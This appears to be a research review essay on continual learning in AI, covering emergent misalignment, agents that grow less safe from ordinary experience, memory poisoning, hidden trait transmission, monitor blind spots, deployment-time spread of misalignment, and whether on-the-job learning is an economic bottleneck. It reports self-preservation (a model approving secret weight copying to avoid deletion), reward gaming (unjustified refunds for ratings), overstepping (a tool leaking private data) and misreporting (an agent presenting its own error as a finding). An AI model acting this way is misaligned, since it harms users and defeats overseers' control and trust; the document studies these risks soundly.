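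There is limited experimental evidence for a simpler kind of spread, in which no agent needs to have influence as a goal. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that rule-breaking strategies spread by imitation in groups of agents.

### From insecure code to broad misalignment

The best-known evidence that training on a narrow task can have broad effects comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was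 about 50 percent.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example for a lesson. The researchers therefore suspect that the training taught the model something about the assistant's intentions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. Other explanations are that training strengthens a misaligned persona the model already contains, or that the effect comes from the training process itself.

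These figures overstate how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team picked the questions behind the 20 percent figure after seeing interesting answers to them. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and compared how they completed 240 sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did once.

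They also found that misalignment appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while preserving at least 90 percent of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had studied a smaller model and concluded that the skill and the misalignment developed too closely together for early stopping to be a simple fix.

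Even if early stopping works, it suits a training run with a planned end. A model that learns from its daily work may keep practising tasks it mastered months ago, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw the problem emerge in that situation.

It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes a study of three remedies that made misalignment rarer, although certain triggers, including harmless prompts, still produced it. A tester who didn't use one of these triggers would wrongly conclude that the model was fixed.

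For an accounts office's assistant, reward hacking is a more realistic source of misalignment than training on thousands of deliberately harmful examples, which an office would not normally do. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in its scoring. Betley and colleagues cite work that found emergent misalignment in models trained on reward hacking. Cursor's Composer did something similar to reward hacking when it learned to make broken tool calls to avoid a penalty, though Cursor reported no broader change in its behaviour.

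### When ordinary experience makes agents less safe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents can become less safe by learning from ordinary work. In one experiment, a coding agent with frozen weights worked on standard software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for malicious code before this work, but only 54.4 percent with the strategies in its context window. The share of these requests it carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

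Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models invented work histories that linked certain actions to high customer ratings. Several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then chose an action that fit this pattern but harmed the customer or the company in more than 60 percent of 40 test cases. Without the histories, none of the models did so. The researchers wrote the histories to test this weakness, so the figure doesn't show how often models would make such choices in real work.

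In a less contrived simulation, an agent handled 100 rounds of customer service. It behaved safely at first, but its safety collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. When models instead trained their own weights on tasks they had generated, safety declined gradually.

Remedies exist for both, but neither restored the original level of safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. For one of the self-trained models, additional safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent.

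Saved strategies make the prompt longer, and a longer prompt can make a model behave worse whatever it contains. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ruled out length as the explanation for the worse behavior. Their agents gathered experience from harmless web tasks and then received harmful requests. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

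| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving more lessons from successful tasks made agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless. They think this is because such experience teaches an agent how to finish a job but not when to decline one. Adding experience of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem, but the agents then refused some harmless requests too.

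*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could revise their own instructions, memory procedures or skills with otherwise identical agents that could not. All worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, finances and health records. The researchers used an automated search to find safety tests that the learning agent failed and its counterpart passed. In the main results, the learning agents failed 316 of 720 tests and the others failed none, but the zero mostly reflects how the tests were chosen.

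Across all 3,435 tests tried in the search, the learning agents failed 32 percent and the others 24 percent. This is better evidence, although the search targeted failures, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer. But learning also raised the share of completed tasks from 36 to 47 percent in the main results.

Skills were the most dangerous thing for these agents to revise. Agents that could change their skills failed 56 percent of the main tests, compared with 39 percent for those that could change their instructions and 37 percent for those that could change their memory. One agent wrote a tool that should have hidden private details by default but hid them only on request, so any later task that used the tool without making that request could expose them.

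### What one new fact can change

Facts are usually the least risky thing to learn, but there are exceptions. In *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, Juggins (2026) used 6,903 synthetic documents to teach Qwen3-32B an invented fact about 2027: that a prestigious research group had concluded that the most advanced language models count as moral persons. The training followed the method in *Believe It or Not*.

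Juggins then asked 50 questions about an AI that had stolen bitcoin from its user because it felt exploited. The original model almost never sided with the AI, but the trained model did in 38 percent of its answers. When the original model was given the invented fact in its prompt, it sided with the AI more often than the trained model did.

In longer conversations about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the invented report covered only 11 other models. In one conversation, it approved of secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, however, including one where it could make unauthorised payments to an AI that complained about its work, it behaved much like the original model.

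This was a small experiment, with one model, one fact and about five conversations per scenario. The model's answers in an interview also may not predict its behavior. Still, the result is a reason to treat facts about AI systems differently from facts about who runs Corvane, because a fact's risk depends partly on whether it gives the model a reason to act differently.

### Is text memory safer?

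A common view is that agents should learn through text because people can read and delete it. *MemEvoBench* (2026) supports the case for deletion, reporting that unsafe behaviour dropped substantially when researchers removed the memory an agent had built up. Harmful patterns in a model's weights are much harder to remove.

Readable memory also helps with oversight. A monitor can check what an agent knows as well as what it is doing, and a filter can screen what the agent chose to keep. An agent with a good record of its past actions could explain its decisions better, if it is honest.

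Yet text memory can affect behavior at least as much as changes to the weights. The coding agent refused less often entirely because of text, and Juggins's invented fact had more influence in a prompt than in the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which bad medical or security advice in the context window was enough to cause emergent misalignment in 2 to 17 percent of answers, although insecure code was not.

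Text is also easy to copy and to plant. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, another agent can acquire it by reading them, without anyone stealing weights. Anyone who can email an agent may be able to influence what it saves. A false note looks much like a true one and can affect the agent's work long after the email is gone.

Readable notes help only if someone reads them. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives 10,000 tokens a day as its high estimate for the notes one assistant writes. At that rate, 1,000 assistants would write nearly eight million words a day, and only another model could check them all.

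A checker might also find nothing wrong with advice like "Always finish the task completely," which is sensible for invoices but bad when the request is to move money to an unknown account. Das and colleagues tested a monitor that read one model's reasoning for signs of danger. It caught about 90 percent of failures caused by revised instructions or memory, but only 55 percent of those caused by revised skills, because the reasoning could look harmless while the fault was inside the tool.

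In an extreme case, the text may contain nothing that a person could recognise as a problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. A company that trains its model on saved notes therefore can't rely on reading them first to catch hidden traits. The experiment doesn't show that an agent would pick up such traits just by reading another's notes, because the second model acquired them through training.

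Text memory is probably still the better choice where it is sufficient, mainly because changes to it are much easier to undo. To get this benefit, a company has to control who can write to the memory, keep old versions, and test shared skills before other copies use them.

### Why tests before release lose force

Today, safety training is among the last things to change a model before people use it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage. If the model keeps learning, later experience can weaken the effects of that training.

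Oxford AIGI gives an example that involves no attack. Users sometimes object when a coding assistant refuses a request, and most of those who object have a legitimate purpose. Giving in usually satisfies them, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction will refuse less and less. The report on its refusals, accurate at release, gradually becomes outdated.

Developers also sometimes remove dangerous material, such as information useful for making weapons, from a model's original training data. A frozen model can still look some of it up but can absorb only a limited amount at a time, while a model that keeps learning could study the subject for months.

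Repeating the tests may not be enough, because a model builds up connected memories over months of real work, and these are hard to imitate in a laboratory. Chan adds in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model tested repeatedly may learn from the tests themselves and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

Learning after release can also help with safety. A developer who discovers that an agent behaves badly in an unexpected situation could retrain it quickly instead of waiting for the next major version. The LessWrong post suggests that a model updated every day could also get a little training in its intended character before each update goes out. It is not yet clear whether methods that teach new skills well will work equally well for this kind of training.

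### Testing where a system is heading

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study a system's trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes as it learns. Their behavioural profile, *b*(*s*,*t*), includes what the system can do and tends to do after turn *t* of session *s*. An ordinary safety test measures only the profile at release.

Evaluators would run many copies of the system through long periods of simulated work. For the accounts assistant, each copy might have different clients and managers, some of them dishonest. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and test each copy, for example by asking it to approve a refund without evidence. They would then use the results to train a monitor that predicts a deployed system's profile at a later time, *b*(*s*,*t*+*h*), so that someone can step in before the behaviour changes.

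This may be impossible for some systems. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small initial difference *d*₀ grows roughly as

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ × *e*^(λ*t*)

Nobody knows whether differences between learning agents grow exponentially. If they did, at a rate of λ = 0.1 per session, a difference between two assistants would grow tenfold every 23 sessions. Measuring their starting states 100 times more precisely would then extend a reliable forecast by only 46 sessions.

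A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors, and the simulated copies might reach only the harmless ones. Even without attractors, tests can miss rare failures. If one assistant in 1,000 goes wrong, a test with 100 copies has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures, but using the product in 10,000 offices would lead to about ten. Failures can also come with little warning, as with the customer-service agent that collapsed at round 60.

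Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also want developers to build systems whose learning is easier to predict. A system could stop accumulating experience after a set period, or a monitor could pause learning and restore an earlier state when forecasts become unreliable. They recommend starting with today's memory features. This is still a research proposal, and there are no results yet on how well the forecasts would work for a general-purpose assistant.

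### Misalignment that spreads during deployment

In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that AI companies' risk reports should cover dangerous goals that spread between copies of a model after release. These reports partly rely on tests of a model's behaviour before release. A dangerous goal could arise so rarely that the tests miss it, perhaps only when an agent gets an unusually ambitious task in the real world. It could then spread to other copies through shared code, memory files or the internet.

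The closest precedent Redwood cites is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood sees this as an odd trait that spread during deployment. The behavior was very public, though, while Redwood worries about a goal that agents pursue in secret.

When Redwood reviewed reports on models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.1, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed this kind of spread between copies. Anthropic argued that Mythos was not good enough at secret long-term planning to do it unnoticed. Redwood largely agreed but expects that argument to fail as models improve. It asked Anthropic to treat this spread as a separate risk and to assess whether a model's motivations will stay stable throughout its use.

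Redwood forecasts that this is the most plausible way for models to become consistently hostile in the near future, though quite unlikely with the models it reviewed. The experiments on learning agents show that safety can decline through ordinary experience, but none of those agents developed a lasting secret goal.

### Approving a product that keeps changing

Regulators face the same problem as testers, and they must also decide who is responsible. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend points out that this threshold becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities if the model gains new ones during use.

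Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The insurance agent caused the change but didn't intend it and may not have been able to detect it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model learns. Regulating AI companies instead of individual models would not fully solve this, because the important change happened after the model left the company.

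Oxford AIGI suggests several possible rules. Developers could keep logs of what a model has learned, separate the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safety, or give regulators continuous access. A regulator could also require a new evaluation whenever a model drifts too far from the version it approved.

The last rule needs a good measure of how far the model has moved from the approved version. An assistant that changed its behaviour on only one request in 10,000 would look almost identical to that version, even if the request was to pay a forged invoice. Oxford AIGI therefore hopes that researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact before a failure occurs. Current methods for studying these mechanisms mostly assume that the model stays the same.

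Companies might avoid some of these problems by keeping their fastest-learning systems in-house and releasing tested snapshots, an approach the LessWrong post describes as plausible. Regulators could then approve each snapshot much as they would a frozen model today. But the post also predicts that developers will release open models that learn without such limits, and competition could push other companies to do the same. Continuously monitoring those systems would reduce users' privacy, because an inspector who can see everything an assistant has learned can also see a great deal about the people it works for.

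## Is continual learning still a bottleneck once it is divided?

A bottleneck is a weakness that limits results even when everything else improves. Suppose the accounts assistant can settle a dispute only if it reasons well about the contract and also knows the client's habits. If it knows the habits in only half of cases, it can't succeed more than half the time, however well it reasons. Many weaknesses don't set such a limit because the assistant can work around them, for example by looking up an address it has forgotten.

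### Patel's argument in three premises

Dwarkesh Patel's June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the one with the saxophone analogy, contains an argument with three premises:

- Need: valuable work depends on workers who improve over months.
- Lack: models do not improve in that way.
- No substitute: better prompts, saved summaries and custom training cannot replace such improvement.

If all three are true, companies can't employ models as they employ people until models learn on the job. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. That estimate assumes that nothing improves, so it can't identify a bottleneck by itself. But Patel also expected that more training data would leave white-collar work in much the same position unless continual learning improved too, which would make continual learning a bottleneck.

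The need premise and the lack premise rely on different meanings of "improve". A video editor who improves over six months may remember more about the channel, cut faster, understand what audiences like, learn from which clips did well, and follow Patel's taste more closely. The need premise is plausible because "improve" covers all of these. In that broad sense, though, the lack premise is false, since an assistant with saved notes does get better at some parts of a job. The lack premise is safest when "improve" means that a model's weights change with experience. But an employer has no reason to insist on that, because a letter reaches the right address whether the address came from the weights or from a database.

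The argument works only if "improve" keeps one meaning throughout, which gives a separate version for each ability.

| What "improve" means | Weakest premise | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Remember the firm's facts | No substitute | A searchable database supplies most facts that a question points to |
| Get faster and more reliable with practice | Need | Models arrive with general skills, and scripts can handle fixed routines |
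| Draw general lessons from many cases | Lack | Models that can see earlier problems already do better on later ones |
| Learn from rare or late results | Need | People also learn little from such results unless someone explains them |
| Follow changing wishes | No substitute | The assistant can keep a profile and ask |

The weakest premise in each row is still partly true. Databases don't help much when nobody has worked out what a new fact implies. On Continual Learning Bench, the best system made only about a quarter of the possible gain from experience. Agents in the wholesale simulation rarely acted quickly on delayed consequences. The premise that AI lacks the ability is therefore well supported for credit assignment, although an accountant would also struggle to learn from one unexplained audit.

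Patel's argument holds up best for firm-specific skills that vary too much to script, and for changes in preference that nobody announces, because an assistant that hasn't noticed a change has no reason to ask about it. Patel's video editor needs to cope with both.

### Is it a matter of context and effort?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, rejected the premise that continual learning has no substitute. Lambert called continual learning, as Patel described it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Lambert thought that models already pick up context quickly but that people give them too little of it. Lambert did not know anyone who had put all the relevant context of a job into a form that a model could easily read. Everything published on Interconnects was about 500,000 tokens by GPT-5 Pro's estimate, small enough for some context windows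 of the time, but Lambert had never tried putting it all into one.

Lambert expected longer contexts and stronger models to produce something indistinguishable from continual learning, even if it worked differently from human learning. But he accepted that models might still need further training for the most difficult work, such as new biological research.

Later experiments support part of this. On Continual Learning Bench, a plain record of earlier problems usually helped more than the agent's own notes. But supplying the right context does not always work. When researchers gave GPT-6 Astra only the conversations that showed a user's preference had changed, it still usually chose the wrong reply.

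In his reply to Patel, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that nobody had solved continual learning but thought that even the models of 2025 could transform the economy without it, because firms would reorganise work around what the models could do. He attributed much of Patel's difficulty to technique. A few rewritten paragraphs had taught a model Patel's style within a session, so he suggested that a collection of such examples might do the same at the start of every session. He also suggested that a code comment explaining why an optimization was there might stop Claude Code from undoing it.

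Mowshowitz also thought the comparison with employees was unfair. Many employees spend years learning before they earn a firm more than they cost it. Claude Opus estimated that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, with a little less than half of the learning done on the job, and he considered this estimate reasonable. Companies rarely invested anything like that in an AI system, partly because a better model would soon replace it. Patel's hundred hours were therefore a weak test of how much a model could learn with proper support.

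This reply may be a larger concession than it seems, because the effort is part of the problem. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a dinner with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher there replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because a human worker learns to read one laboratory's slides without anyone building a training system for it, and then learns the next small task in the same way.

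The disagreement is therefore largely about cost. If checking the dots takes ten minutes a week, worth $10, a custom classifier that cost $5,000 would take almost ten years to pay for itself, but one that an agent built for $50 would take five weeks. The no-substitute premise gets weaker as agents get better at building such tools. But someone still has to notice that the laboratory needs the tool, label the examples and check the results, and a job may contain hundreds of tasks this small.

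### Patel's revision

In June, Patel expected the value of models to jump once someone solved continual learning, though he thought imperfect versions would come first. By December he expected gradual progress, comparing it to in-context learning. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could learn from examples in its prompt, and developers have been improving that ability since.

Patel also took up a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents specialise in different jobs and bring what they learn back to a shared "hive mind" model, which would absorb the lessons in batches through distillation. The gains from adding agents would shrink. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal, while the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed.

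Patel suggested that the gains might follow a power law. If the errors that remain after pooling the experience of *N* agents were proportional to *N*^(−0.3), every tenfold increase in agents would halve them. The first thousand agents would remove about 87 percent of the errors that a single agent's experience left behind, and the next 999,000 would remove only another 11 percent of the original total. The exponent is invented, but the gains would diminish in the same general way under any power law. This is one reason Patel doubted that the first company to make progress would leave its competitors behind.

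The revision weakens the idea that continual learning is a single barrier that models have either passed or not. A partial ability to learn on the job would raise the limit on what models can do, but would not remove that limit. Patel also expected other missing abilities to turn out to matter after significant progress on continual learning. If so, continual learning may be one bottleneck among several, and removing it would not be enough to automate most jobs.

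Pooling lessons from a thousand laboratories does little for the macrophage problem, because they would not show how this laboratory prepares its slides. Patel accepted that it is efficient to train common skills, such as using a web browser, into a model once for everyone. The remaining argument is about how much of a job consists of skills that are not common.

### New models as collective learning

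Developers already run a slow version of this shared model. They collect examples, expert-written tasks and some usage data, train a new model, and release it to everyone. In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described how this could gradually become continual learning, with developers fine-tuning the model weekly and later daily on more and more data from real jobs.

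Releases are frequent enough to matter to an employer. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models at about the same time in November 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. A person would usually improve that much by practising, but here the improvement came from developers replacing one model with a better one.

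An accounts manager who pays for "the assistant" could see a similar improvement over six months, even though no copy of the model learned anything in the office. This is a serious problem for the lack premise, at least for general skills.

A new model release can't include information the developer never received. The next model may reconcile invoices much better without including the fact that Corvane sends its corrections by phone. If the firm keeps its correspondence confidential, the developer can't train on it, and the firm has to pass its knowledge on through notes. Training on data from many firms can also make the model less suited to this one. If most firms record a sale on the delivery date and this one uses the payment date, more training on typical accounts could strengthen the model's tendency to use the delivery date.

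Unlike other employers, an AI company can train its next model on its own engineers' work. Results from inside such a company may therefore overstate how much new model releases can do for other workplaces, such as an accounts office.

### Longer tasks without months of practice

Each new model release is a partial test of the bottleneck claim, because general ability improves while the deployed model still doesn't update its weights on the job. If the lack of that learning were holding back a kind of work, results on that work should improve little or not at all.

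AI models have continued to improve quickly on tasks that software can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

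This fits an objection Ryan Greenblatt made in June 2025, also under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. Greenblatt thought that something other than learning on the job limited AI at most useful tasks. In software engineering, models could not then match a person given three hours, mostly because they were poor agents or got confused. They have since improved a great deal at such work without months of learning on the job.

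However, METR's measure leaves out much of what Patel was describing. The tasks are mostly self-contained, and the people who set the human times generally don't have months of experience with the project either. The trend shows that a large and growing amount of work does not need on-the-job learning, but it provides little evidence about work that does.

METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, and they did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

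One way to diagnose such failures is to ask how a skilled newcomer would do on their first day. A newcomer might also design evaluations that METR's staff found useless, because they would lack the staff's experience of which evaluations are informative. Missing on-the-job learning is a reasonable explanation for that failure, but a poor one for the philosophical arguments, which a capable person could assess without having worked at METR.

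Judgement and learning overlap, since people acquire judgement partly by seeing how their decisions turn out. Reinforcement learning has worked well in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. The credit assignment problem therefore also arises in the developer's training. An agent learning on the job would have to learn from the same rare and unclear results, so letting it update its weights in use would not solve the problem.

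### Research work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to ordinary employment, because it measures performance on tasks that the company's researchers actually gave to agents. In October 2026, agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed about 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Both kinds of work happen at OpenAI, so unfamiliarity with the company doesn't by itself explain the difference. The inference code could depend more on things that only experienced engineers know, or it could simply be harder. Comparing the agents with engineers in their first week would help distinguish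 these explanations.

The doubling from 23 to 46 percent also has more than one possible cause. Newer models were better, but some of the increase may have come from researchers learning on the job which tasks to give the models and how to describe them.

Models seem to do much better on METR's tests than in OpenAI's daily work. The best public models succeeded half the time on tests that take a person up to 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents succeeded almost half the time on tasks of two to four hours. METR's tasks were roughly seven to 13 times as long, a wider gap than the uncertainty in its human completion times would explain. The gap is wider still at an 80 percent success rate, where Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long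 as those in Google's.

Naam attributes the gap to the choice of test tasks, which have to be clear enough for software to grade, while real work is messy. A lack of continual learning could produce the same gap, because an experienced employee knows many things that the request leaves out. But real requests can also be vague, badly chosen or impossible, and learning would help with only some of these problems. The figures can't show how much each cause contributes.

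People also still supply much of the judgement. OpenAI wrote in a related post from September that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. When an agent completes a two-hour task, someone with years of experience has usually chosen the question.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's study of Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version. The study is evidence that weak on-the-job learning isn't stopping people and models from doing faster research together, but it doesn't show that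 the models could do without the people, who remember last year's failed experiments.

### The work that no model did well enough

Epoch AI's results are the best recent evidence for Patel's side. Its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results as they would an employee's. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard for employees on any task in the November round either.

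Employees have had months to learn what Epoch wants, so the gap could come from a lack of learning, but the individual failures suggest several causes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A careful newcomer would probably have noticed the mistake. The cause was GPT-6 Astra's own recent decision, so it did not need a longer memory to find it.

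Fable 5.1 failed the graphic design task in a different way. Hong and colleagues gave it many examples of Epoch's style, but it still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Because the examples were available, the model failed to learn from them rather than failing to store something between sessions. A better memory would not fix this failure, which also counts against Lambert's expectation that supplying enough context will be sufficient.

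Models in the November round also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference would seriously hinder learning without supervision, because an agent that practised for six months and judged its attempts by its own taste could learn to make cluttered charts more consistently.

Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, but not of an Epoch employee. A contractor has general skill without local experience, so what the models still lacked on that task may well have been what Epoch's employees learn on the job.

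Other gaps closed without any such learning. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent, the same as GPT-6 Astra, but Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent in November, 17 points more than Fable 5.1 had in October. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable 5.2 removed about half of its predecessor's remaining shortfall within weeks.

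Epoch tested finished work and did not measure improvement over months. To measure how much of the shortfall comes from the model's inability to learn on the job, Epoch could give a model and a skilled outsider the same tasks for three months, with the same comments from editors after each attempt. If both began at 80 percent and only the outsider reached 100, that inability would be the likely cause. If the outsider met the standard in the first week, Epoch would have to look for another cause.
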